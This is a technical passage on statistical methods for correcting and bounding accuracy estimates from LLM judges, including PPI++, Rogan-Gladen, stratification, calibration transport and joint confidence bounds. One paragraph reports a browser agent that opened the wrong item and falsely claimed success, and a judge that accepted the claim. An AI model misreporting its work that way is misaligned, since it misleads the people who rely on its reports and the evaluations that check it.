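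Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit that curve by isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher judge score never predicts a lower grade. The procedure sorts the labelled outputs by judge score. Wherever a score has a lower average grade than the score below it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their joint average. For example, if equal numbers of outputs have judge scores of 60, 70 and 80, with average grades of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the fitted values are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65. Merging leaves the overall average grade unchanged. A second version also accounts for answer length, since judges often reward length for its own sake.

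The evaluator uses the fitted curve to convert every judge score into a predicted label, then averages the predictions. As in PPI, the evaluator then adds the average of label minus prediction over the labelled outputs. For this step, each labelled output's prediction comes from a curve fitted without that output, because a curve looks too accurate on the data used to fit it.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five language model configurations, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The trusted grades came from GPT-5 rather than from people, and each cost about 16 times as much as a grade from the judge. The experiment therefore shows how well the method recovers the average grade of a more expensive model. Human grades may be harder to predict.

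Coverage depended heavily on how the interval treated the fitted curve. Landesberg and Narayan tried between 250 and 2,500 prompts, with trusted grades for 5% or 25% of them:

- Intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions.
- Nominal 95% intervals that treated the curve as known exactly contained it in only 15% to 52% of cases.
- Intervals that estimated the curve's uncertainty by leaving out parts of the labelled data reached 70% to 89%.
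- With the gap correction and a bootstrap, which resamples the data and refits the curve 2,000 times, coverage was between 93% and 99%.

The 93% came from the smallest setting, with 250 prompts and about 12 trusted grades. With 1,000 prompts and 5% trusted grades, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance, so leaving it out is a serious mistake. These figures exclude one of the five configurations. The researchers had instructed it to give unhelpful answers, and the curve was wrong for it.

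In a separate comparison on 9,999 preference pairs, where the judge's average J was 0.41, their 95% intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's, with similar coverage. Some gap is expected because reducing a score to a verdict loses information, but this one is surprisingly large. For a pass-or-fail judge with that J and evenly split preferences, PPI++ would be only about 2.4 times as precise as Rogan-Gladen, so the rest of the gap must come from the continuous scores or from the experiment's set-up.

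The comparison also confirmed that Rogan-Gladen is less biased than the isotonic estimate when the calibration set is unbalanced. When the researchers changed the share of wins in the calibration set from about 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, the isotonic estimate was off by 0.14 in the same direction, while the average bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.007.

### A separate weight in each stratum

One λ for the whole evaluation is a compromise between strata where the judge is informative and strata where it isn't. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give each stratum its own. The evaluator draws a fixed number of labelled outputs from each stratum, computes a PPI++ estimate θ̂_k with its own λ_k, and combines them with the known weights:

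θ̂ = Σ w_k θ̂_k, with variance Σ w_k² V_k

V_k is the variance of the PPI++ estimate within stratum k. With pass-or-fail grades and the best λ_k, it equals the maximum-likelihood variance from the previous section, computed with the stratum's own accuracy, error rates and sample sizes. The samples are independent, so the variances add. An approximate 95% interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that sum.

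Fisch and colleagues prove that in large samples this variance is never above that of pooled PPI++ if the evaluator divides both labels and verdicts among the strata in proportion to the weights. The reason is familiar from survey sampling. In a simple random sample, the number of outputs from each stratum varies by chance, and a sample with too many agent tasks has a lower pass rate for that reason alone. Fixing the number from each stratum removes this part of the variance and leaves only the variation within strata. The two variances are equal only if the average human grade and the average judge grade are both the same in every stratum. The result holds even with one common λ, and choosing the best λ_k for each stratum can only lower the variance further. The guarantee does not cover other divisions of the labels, although a well-chosen one can do better than the proportional split.

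In the example, the standard errors of the overall accuracy from 300 human labels are:

| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.0181 | 0.0169 |
| PPI++ | 0.0150 | 0.0140 |

Most of the drop in standard error from 0.0150 to 0.0140 comes from fixing the sample size in each stratum, since using the pooled weight of 0.51 in every stratum would still give 0.0142. Separate weights matter more for the estimates for individual strata. On agent tasks, the pooled weight gives a standard error of 0.131, slightly worse than ignoring the judge, while the stratum's own weight of 0.21 gives 0.127.

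Differences between strata can be much larger than this. Fisch and colleagues simulated two equal strata in which the judge's scores had different biases or different amounts of noise. Pooled PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, and stratified PPI++ was far better than both. When the strata were alike, stratifying neither helped nor hurt.

They then used three real datasets, dividing each into ten strata by the automatic grader's scores and repeating each evaluation 1,000 times. Seahorse has 2,727 machine-written summaries with human labels for whether the source document supports them. AttributedQA has answers with a supporting document; humans graded 1,000 of them, and the automatic grader alone graded 3,000. Galaxy has 16,743 images that people and an image classifier sorted into spiral galaxies and others. The table shows how much narrower the 95% intervals were than intervals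 from human labels alone, at the points where stratifying helped most.

| Dataset | Pooled PPI++ | Stratified PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 10% | 20% |
| AttributedQA | 20% | 30% |
| Galaxy | 25% | 35% |

Part of the gain came from giving more labels to strata where the grader seemed less certain. With that allocation, 300 human labels on Seahorse were about as informative as 600 without an automatic grader. Doubling the labels narrows an interval by 29%, so this is a larger gain than the 20% in the table.

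Fisch and colleagues acknowledge practical limits to the method. The evaluator has to define the strata before collecting labels and be able to sample a set number from each. The theory does not cover labels already collected without regard to the strata. The interval is also for overall accuracy only, so it can't show whether several strata meet a standard at once.

### How many labels a judge can save

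With unlimited judge verdicts, the PPI++ estimate still has a variance of θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/m, where ρ² is the squared correlation between human and judge grades. Each human label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, so the evaluator saves a share ρ² of the human labels needed for the same precision. In the example, the savings are 41% for short answers, 34% for long answers and 3% for agent tasks.

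*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that, for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased estimator that uses only the human labels and the judge's verdicts can have lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. The proof applies the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators.

They also show that when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge saves at most half of the labels. The formal condition is that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

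An example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and its judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it fails all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all correct answers that it also fails. Only half of the 200 answers it fails are then wrong. For this judge, ρ² is (2θ − 1)/(2θ), which is 0.44 at the model's accuracy of θ = 0.9 and rises towards 0.5 as θ approaches 1. Dorner and colleagues obtain the general result by checking every other way of distributing the judge's mistakes.

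The limit depends on how many mistakes the judge makes relative to the model it grades, so better judges don't remove it if the models they grade improve as well. It loosens when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many, each label could be worth up to four labels. A judge can make fewer mistakes when judging is easier than the task, for example because it has a reference solution. The limit also doesn't apply when a strong judge grades a much weaker model.

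In practice, the savings in labels were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues computed the ceiling on these savings for models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The judge answered each question itself and marked a model's answer correct if it matched its own. Even at the ceiling, a ground-truth label combined with the judge's verdicts was worth less than two labels used alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the ceiling somewhat, but it stayed below two labels when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

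Stratifying by subject could in principle avoid the limit, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger models, the value of a label varied a lot by subject but stayed below two in all 57 subjects. When Claude judged GPT-4, the value exceeded two in six subjects.

### The label-efficiency ratio

Choi and colleagues asked a similar question about newer models and got a much bleaker answer. Their label-efficiency ratio is the number of human labels that direct grading needs, divided by the number that judge-assisted evaluation needs for the same precision:

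η = θ(1 − θ) J² / [ θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f)) ]²

A ratio above 1 means the evaluator needs fewer labels with the judge than without it. Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs on each benchmark. Only six pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama 3.1 8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the ratio was 0.25, so the evaluator would need four times as many labels as without the judge.

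These numbers are about the Rogan-Gladen correction. They don't apply to PPI, whose large-sample ratio can't fall below 1 with the best λ. For the example, with unlimited verdicts, the two ratios are:

| Stratum | Error-rate correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| Long answers | 0.52 | 1.51 |
| Agent tasks | 0.03 | 1.03 |

The same is true at the error rates Choi and colleagues measured. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, the error-rate correction with this judge has a ratio of 0.27, but PPI++ would still save about a fifth of the labels. The finding is therefore a strong argument against using Rogan-Gladen to save labels on a fresh random sample, but it doesn't show that the judges are useless.

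Even this ratio overstates the correction's benefit, because it assumes unlimited free verdicts and the ideal mix of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. Finding enough bad outputs can take many extra labels. Choi and colleagues also calculated the price per human label at which the savings would cover the judge's running costs. This break-even price was about $0.09 for the best pair and ranged from $0.34 to $21.55 for the other five.

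### PPI with few labels

The guarantee that PPI++ is never worse than human labels alone assumes that the evaluator knows the best λ. In practice, the evaluator estimates λ from the same few human labels, and the error in that estimate adds to the variance. Choi and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Eyre and Madras and by Mani and colleagues, which found that this extra uncertainty can be substantial.

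A standard result for normally distributed data gives a rough idea of how much estimating λ increases the variance. With m labels, the variance is multiplied by about (m − 2)/(m − 3), so the judge helps only if ρ² is above 1/(m − 2). For the 75 labelled long answers, the threshold is 0.014 and ρ² is 0.34, so the added variance hardly matters. For the 15 agent tasks, the threshold is 0.077 and ρ² is 0.03, so the evaluator would do slightly better to ignore the judge.

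With few labels, coverage can degrade less than precision. In the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time even with about 20 labels, for true accuracies between 0.1 and 0.9. The intervals used a transformation that keeps them between 0 and 1.

Outside that range, PPI++ can fail in the same way as the usual error bar. If humans pass all 15 labelled outputs in a stratum, the estimated covariance between their labels and the judge's verdicts is zero. This makes λ zero, so the interval has zero width whatever the judge's verdicts are. At a true accuracy of 0.95, this happens in 46% of samples. Fisch and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only for large samples and refer evaluators who need a stronger one to finite-sample methods. When all 15 outputs pass, evaluators can still use the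 exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which needs only the human labels.

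## Why one calibration does not serve every stratum or model

Because only 15 agent tasks are labelled, an evaluator might pool all 300 labels, measure the judge's error rates once and use them everywhere. Overall, the judge passes 93.6% of the good outputs and 32.7% of the bad ones. These pooled rates have a J of 0.609 and give exactly the right overall accuracy: (0.869 − 0.327)/0.609 = 0.89.

### Pooled error rates in the example

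The same two rates give wrong answers for the individual strata:

| Stratum | True accuracy | Raw score | Corrected with pooled rates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.95 | 0.908 | 0.953 | +0.003 |
| Long answers | 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.744 | −0.056 |
| Agent tasks | 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.736 | +0.236 |
| Overall | 0.89 | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0 |

The judge passes 70% of bad agent tasks, but the pooled correction uses a rate of 32.7%, so it removes far too few false passes. Long answers are truly 30 points better than agent tasks, but after the correction their scores differ by less than one point.

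The errors cancel in the overall score only because the weights are the same as in the calibration set. Suppose users start giving the assistant more agent tasks, so the weights change from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, while nothing changes within any stratum. The true overall accuracy falls to 0.80, but the pooled correction gives 0.85, which is slightly further from the truth than the raw score of 0.84. Plain PPI with the old labels adds the old average gap of 0.021 to the new raw score and gives 0.86, which is even less accurate.

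If only the weights have changed, the evaluator can estimate each stratum from its own labels and combine the estimates with the new weights. With PPI++ in each stratum, the standard error of the overall score is about 0.034, up from 0.014 under the old weights. Nearly all of it comes from the agent tasks.

### The size of the bias

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give a formula for the error that remains when an evaluator measures the judge on one set of outputs and corrects scores on another. In the notation used here, the bias of the corrected score in large samples is

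B = [ θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(f − f₀) ] / J₀

Here s₀, f₀ and J₀ describe the judge on the calibration set, while θ, s and f describe the outputs under evaluation. The numerator is the difference between the judge's actual raw score and the one it would produce with the calibration set's error rates. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides this difference by J₀, which magnifies it.

For the agent tasks, the sensitivity term is 0.50 × (0.85 − 0.936) = −0.043 and the false-positive term is 0.50 × (0.70 − 0.327) = +0.186. Their sum, divided by 0.609, is the error of 0.236 in the table. For short answers, the two terms almost cancel. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not reduce the bias, because the bias would be the same even if the rates were measured perfectly.

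The formula applies even to a judge that treats all models alike. Ameur and colleagues assume that the verdict depends on the trajectory (the record of an agent's steps) and on whether the agent succeeded, but not on which agent it was. Agents still differ in their trajectories, so the judge's average error rates differ between agents. Even a judge with high average sensitivity can cause a lot of bias this way if an agent's successes are concentrated where the sensitivity is low, whereas a low but constant sensitivity causes none.

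Biases that differ between agents can also change the agents' ranking. If agent A is truly better than agent B, B still gets the higher corrected score when its bias exceeds A's by more than the true gap between them.

Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluation of four agents 250 times. They gave the correction the exact average error rates of the calibration set, so almost all the remaining error came from applying those rates to other agents. The largest bias was 0.245, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in only 1.6% of cases. The correction never recovered the full ranking of the agents. When they used the judge's exact error rates for each kind of trajectory instead, interval coverage rose to about 94%. Human labels on a random sample of each agent's own episodes worked about as well. The agents are partly synthetic, so these results show what can happen when error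 rates vary strongly between agents, but don't estimate how often that happens in practice.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts from the same judge isn't a general remedy. Suppose the judge gives three independent verdicts on every output. Its false-positive rate on agent tasks then rises from 0.70 to 0.78, because majority voting amplifies errors that the judge makes more than half the time. The pooled J improves from 0.61 to 0.70, yet the pooled correction's estimate for agent tasks rises from 0.74 to 0.82. Real verdicts are far from independent, so voting usually changes much less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated errors by Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, where five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

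### How much real judges vary

The same judge can be much more informative on one subject than on another. When Mistral Large graded Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, Fiedler estimated a J of 0.516 in maths, 0.446 in engineering, 0.382 in biology and 0.184 in law.

A stronger judge may improve accuracy on only some kinds of items. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with the 32-billion version raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68%, but accuracy on PandaLM, a broader set of human comparisons, went from 78% to 77%. No judge in that study was the best on all four datasets.

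For agents, the length of the trajectory seems to matter a great deal. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 trajectories from agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, and experts marked each as a success or a failure. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of these data, which divided the trajectories into thirds by length:

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, long or capped third |
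|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

Among the longest runs, all three judges rejected more than half of the successful ones. When the analysts measured error rates on three agents and used them to correct the fourth agent's results, the bias ranged from −0.186 to +0.097. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis. They warn that length alone may not cause the drop, since long runs could be harder to judge for other reasons.

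The original paper compares judges by benchmark instead. When its GPT-4o judge passed a trajectory, experts agreed 94.6% of the time on WorkArena, which tests tasks in business software, but only 63.0% on VisualWebArena, which requires interpreting images. Some of that difference may come from how often the agents succeeded, because a judge with fixed error rates wrongly passes more trajectories when more of them fail.

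Its results on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, are harder to explain in this way. The judge gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 52.6% and one based on GPT-4o a rate of 50.0%. Experts put them at 33.3% and 42.3%. If the judge had the same error rates for both agents and a positive J, the expected raw scores would be in the right order. Each agent attempted at most 100 of these tasks, so Qwen2.5-VL's lead in the judge's scores is only two or three tasks and could be due to chance. But the judge overrated the Qwen2.5-VL agent by 19 points and the GPT-4o agent by only 8.

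One cause of such errors is that judges tend to accept an agent's own account of what it did. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. Such a judge will have a higher false-positive rate for agents that describe their failures as successes.

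### Comparing two models with one calibration set

Reusing error rates is most attractive when a developer already has labels for the current model and wants to compare it with a new one. Fiedler tested this by treating Qwen 2.5 7B as the current model and Gemma 3 12B as the challenger. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly better by 0.048. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

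| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excludes zero. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. With the estimated rates, the transport formula gives a bias of about −0.46 for Gemma 3, nearly all of which comes from this difference in sensitivity.

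PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size by a factor of about three. Across the two judges, three of its four intervals missed the true value. The misses were not independent, because all the estimates used the same random split of the questions, and an unlucky split would push them all the same way. Still, with the larger label budget, the estimate was more than three standard errors from the true gap, which should rarely happen by chance. In maths, engineering and law, all the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap.

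PPI++ avoids the bias from sharing a calibration only because it uses labels for both models. Fiedler shows that if only one model has labels, the estimate for the other is unbiased only when the weight λ equals 1/J, even if the judge's error rates are the same for both. With that weight, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula and magnifies any difference in error rates in the same way.

### J and ΔJ as warning signs

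Fiedler recommends that evaluators check two quantities before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is each model's J, with a confidence interval, because a low J makes the correction unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference between the two models' J values. If the confidence interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the models should not share a calibration set.

In biology, both checks gave a clear warning. With Mistral Large, the interval for Gemma 3's J included zero, and ΔJ was −0.289, with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125. Fiedler notes that the checks need labels for both models, which offsets part of the saving expected from sharing.

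Sharing a calibration can bias the score even when ΔJ is near zero, because changes in s and f can cancel in J but add up in the transport formula. If the judge's pass rate is five points higher for a new model on both good and bad outputs, J stays the same, but the corrected score is too high by 0.05/J. A similar shift occurred in engineering, where Mistral Large passed 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, and also passed somewhat more of Gemma 3's correct answers. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction estimated a gap of +0.208 (interval 0.122 to 0.319) when the true gap was 0.012. An evaluator should therefore compare s and f separately as well as J.

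Even small differences in judge reliability can change the result of a close comparison. In maths, the true gap between the two models was only 0.003, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero with both judges. With the shared correction, Gemma 3 still appeared significantly worse, by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other.

### New versions of the same agent

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether successive versions of one agent are similar enough to share a calibration set. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software issues and automated tests check the results. Three judges graded the fixes from 35 public submissions on 250 issues without seeing the test results. Li chose 20 pairs of versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges.

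Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In nearly a quarter of the bootstrap samples, at least one old version had an estimated J of zero or below, so the correction was undefined.

Correction can make a close comparison worse. Let δ be the numerator of the transport formula, with the old version as the calibration set. If two versions are equally accurate, the raw comparison is off by δ and the corrected one by δ/J₀. With a J₀ of 0.5, an error of 4 points becomes 8. The raw comparison also multiplies the true difference by J₀, which causes a large error when the versions differ a lot, and the correction removes that error. The correction is therefore more useful for large differences than for the small ones that often separate successive releases.

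Li also points out that the correction magnifies sampling noise, so not all of the rise to 19.5 points comes from changes in the judge's error rates. But such changes had a detectable effect in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In eight cases, the judge's scores alone indicated a significant improvement that the tests could not confirm.

On the same issues, judges accepted a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable agents. A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, found the same association, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Better agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The tests could also explain part of the trend, because they sometimes reject working fixes, and capable agents may write more of these wrongly rejected fixes.

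The judge's error rates can change even if it treats both versions identically on every issue. If the new version solves more issues whose fixes are hard to recognise as correct, the judge's average sensitivity falls. An agent's style can also affect them. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that does not affect the benchmark's score.

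### When reuse is sound

Lee and colleagues defend reusing a calibration when the share of good outputs changes but s and f stay the same. This is useful in practice because evaluators often collect human labels once, while new outputs keep arriving in batches of varying quality.

Suppose an update lowers the accuracy of the assistant's long answers from 0.80 to 0.50, while s stays at 0.90 and f at 0.30. The raw score falls to 0.60. With the old error rates, Rogan-Gladen gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50, the correct value. With the old labels, plain PPI gives 0.62 and PPI++ gives 0.70. PPI++ makes the best use of fresh labels, but it has the largest error of the three here because it relies on the share of good outputs among those that the judge passes, which has fallen from 92% to 75%.

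The condition holds by design if the evaluator draws good and bad outputs at random from the same pool and changes only their proportions, for example by labelling extra failures. It is also plausible when the judge compares short answers with a reference solution, because length and style then have little influence. It is much less plausible for a new model or a substantially improved one. Whatever raised the accuracy may also have changed which mistakes remain, and Li's results suggest that the remaining mistakes can be harder to detect.

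For judges that respond to length or style, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's estimate, and then combining the estimates. In the example, this gives the right answer under any weights, but every stratum needs enough labels and a J clearly above zero.

Uneven errors don't always change a conclusion. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in several languages, compared three judges with human grades on 400 items. All three ranked the agents in the same order as the human grades did. But only two of the benchmark's seven evaluation functions use a judge, so judge errors had less room to affect the ranking.

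### Multicalibrated judges

The features that mislead a judge often overlap, while strata don't. For example, one answer can be long, come from the judge's own model family and appear first in a comparison. A separate stratum for every combination of these features would leave very few labels in each. Multicalibration, introduced in 2018, corrects a judge's confidence within many overlapping groups at once. "Calibration" here has its machine-learning meaning, that stated confidence matches how often the judge is right.

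The procedure starts from the judge's confidence that people would prefer one answer to another. It searches the labelled data for a group and a range of confidence in which how often people prefer the answer differs from the judge's confidence. It then adjusts those confidence scores and repeats until the remaining gaps are small. For instance, if the judge reports 80% confidence in longer answers that people prefer only 65% of the time, the procedure lowers those scores.

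*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to judges with a method called CaLLM, which uses the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the two answers. This lets it find problem groups nobody has named. The researchers tested it on five datasets of paired answers, with a 30-billion-parameter open model as the judge, and measured the largest calibration error among groups defined by answer position, length or model family. The table shows the median reduction in that error compared with the judge's original confidence.

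| Source of bias | CaLLM | Best of four existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which groups the method should check reduced the remaining length error by about another third on average.

The method limits each group's error relative to the expected sampling noise, so the guaranteed bound on the average error within a group is larger for rarer groups. Other things equal, the bound for agent tasks (weight 0.05) would be about 3.7 times as large as the bound for short answers (weight 0.70). The amount of labelled data also matters. The position error after correction was 2.8% on the largest dataset (73,900 comparisons) and 13.4% on the smallest (709), though part of the 13.4% is probably measurement noise.

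An evaluator could estimate a stratum's accuracy by averaging such a judge's corrected confidence over the stratum's outputs, but the paper tests only paired comparisons and gives no confidence interval for this average. Like PPI++, the corrected confidence also depends on how often outputs with a given score were good in the labelled data. It can therefore adapt to a new mix of groups, but a change in accuracy within a group can make it wrong again.

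## Bounds that hold for all strata at once

Giving each stratum its own labels removes the bias of a shared calibration, but the evaluator then has several bounds, any of which can be wrong. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of the three 95% bounds in the example is wrong is about 14%. If the samples are dependent, that chance can be anywhere from 5%, if the bounds always fail together, to 15%, if no two ever do.

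### Dividing the error probability

Bonferroni's method gives each of K bounds an error probability of δ/K. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is δ. This argument does not need independence. With three strata and δ = 0.05, each bound gets 1.67%, and the exact bounds from the human labels change as follows:

| Stratum | Human passes | Separate 95% lower bounds | Joint 95% lower bounds |
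|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 200 of 210 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| Long answers | 60 of 75 | 0.708 | 0.682 |
| Agent tasks | 8 of 15 | 0.300 | 0.248 |

Because the bounds hold for all strata at once, the evaluator can look through them and report the smallest. The next section explains what the smallest bound implies for the overall score.

If the strata have independent samples, Šidák's method allows each bound a slightly larger error probability a, found by solving (1 − a)^K = 1 − δ. For three strata, a is 1.70% instead of Bonferroni's 1.67%. This raises the bounds in the example by less than 0.001, so Bonferroni's method, which doesn't require independence, gives almost the same bounds.

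### The cost in labels

The cost is easiest to calculate when no failures turn up. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study how to certify that a search tool has missed few relevant documents, for example in a legal case. Their formula applies to any failure rate. If the true rate were ε or higher, n random labels would show no failure with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to δ/K gives

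n = ln(K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For failure rates below 5% and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Strata | Labels per stratum | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 3 | 80 | 240 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 |

Most of the total comes from having to label every stratum. Without correction, ten strata would need 590 labels. The correction grows only with the logarithm of K, so even 100 strata would need 149 labels each. A stricter limit of 1% on the failure rate requires 299 labels for one stratum and 528 for each of ten.

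These are minimum numbers, because a plan that allows no failures will often fail to certify a good model. If the true failure rate is 1% in all three strata, the chance of seeing no failures in 240 labels is 9%. Allowing one failure per stratum raises the requirement to 119 labels each and increases the chance of certifying all three to about 30%.

### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni when the evaluator wants to know which strata meet a standard but doesn't need a bound for each. The evaluator computes a p-value for each stratum, which is the probability of seeing at least as many passes as were observed if the stratum's true accuracy were exactly at the standard. The evaluator then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with δ/K, the second with δ/(K − 1), and so on up to δ. They certify strata in this order and stop at the first p-value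 above its threshold.

Suppose the standards are 0.90 for short answers, 0.70 for long answers and 0.25 for agent tasks:

| Stratum | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.0045 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| Agent tasks | 0.0173 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Long answers | 0.035 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni certifies only the short answers, while Holm certifies all three strata. To see why Holm is valid, suppose m strata truly miss their standards. Before the first false certification, the evaluator has certified at most K − m strata, so the threshold at that point is at most δ/m. The chance that any of the m strata gets a p-value that low is at most m × δ/m = δ.

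*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt, applies Holm's correction to families of four tests.

### The bootstrap of the largest error

Bonferroni can be too strict when the estimates are strongly correlated, for example when overlapping groups share labels. The bootstrap can estimate how much correction the data actually need:

1. Resample the labelled data many times, and recompute every estimate and its standard error.
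2. In each resample, divide each estimate's error by its standard error, and record the largest result.
3. Find the 95% quantile c of these largest errors.
4. Subtract c standard errors from each original estimate to get the joint lower bounds.

For a single normally distributed estimate, c is 1.645. For three independent estimates it is 2.12, compared with Bonferroni's 2.13, so the bootstrap barely improves on Bonferroni for separate strata like those in the example. For ten estimates with pairwise correlations of 0.9, c is about 2.1 and Bonferroni's multiplier is 2.58. But the bootstrap is approximate and can fail with few labels. If all 15 labelled outputs in a stratum pass, every resample from that stratum is identical, and the bootstrap estimate of its uncertainty is zero.

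### Claims that need no correction

If the evaluator makes only one claim, that every stratum meets its standard, each test can use the full δ. The evaluator makes this claim only if every test succeeds. If a stratum misses its standard, its test succeeds with probability at most δ, so the probability of making a false claim is also at most δ. This is the intersection-union test, which Berger applied to acceptance sampling in 1982. It works whether or not the strata are independent. To show failure rates below 5%, it needs 59 labels in each of ten strata instead of 104.

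If all three p-values were 0.04, this test would support the claim that every stratum passes, although Holm's method would certify none of them. But the evaluator must choose this claim in advance and certify nothing if any test fails. Certifying only the strata that passed would need a correction for multiple testing, because with ten independent strata exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test can be as high as 40%.

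Researchers sometimes apply a correction that their test does not need. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, revise the scoring instructions given to an LLM grader. They accept a revision only if exact bounds show that it corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoils at most 8% of the correct decisions at each score boundary under test. They divide δ equally among these bounds. Because a revision must pass every bound, the chance of wrongly accepting one would stay at or below δ even if each bound used the full δ. With δ = 0.05, one correction bound and three bounds on spoiled decisions, dividing δ raises the minimum number of initially correct decisions needed for each 8% limit from 36 to 53. The researchers need to divide δ only if they also report the bounds as jointly valid.

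An evaluator can also avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do for a series of search tools. The evaluator tests each stratum at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A false certification can occur only if the first stratum that truly misses its standard passes its test, which has probability at most δ. Unlike the intersection-union test, this procedure lets the evaluator keep the strata certified before the failure. But if the first stratum fails, the evaluator can certify nothing, even if every other stratum meets its standard.

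### A joint bound for corrected scores

The bounds so far use only human labels. To bound a score corrected with the judge's error rates, the evaluator needs limits on all three inputs: a lower limit p_low for the raw score, and upper limits f_high and s_high for the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. If all three limits hold, then

p_low ≤ p = θs + (1 − θ)f ≤ θ s_high + (1 − θ) f_high

Solving for θ gives the lower bound

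θ ≥ (p_low − f_high) / (s_high − f_high)

If p_low is below f_high, the evaluator sets the bound to 0, because false passes alone could explain the raw score. The formula uses the upper limit for s because fewer good outputs would produce the same raw score with a more sensitive judge.

Clopper-Pearson limits make the bound valid at any sample size. The numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set are random, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that an exact binomial bound stays valid when the sample size is random, as long as the count is binomial for each possible size. The proof does not cover calibration items that differ from the outputs under evaluation, so s and f must still be right for the stratum.

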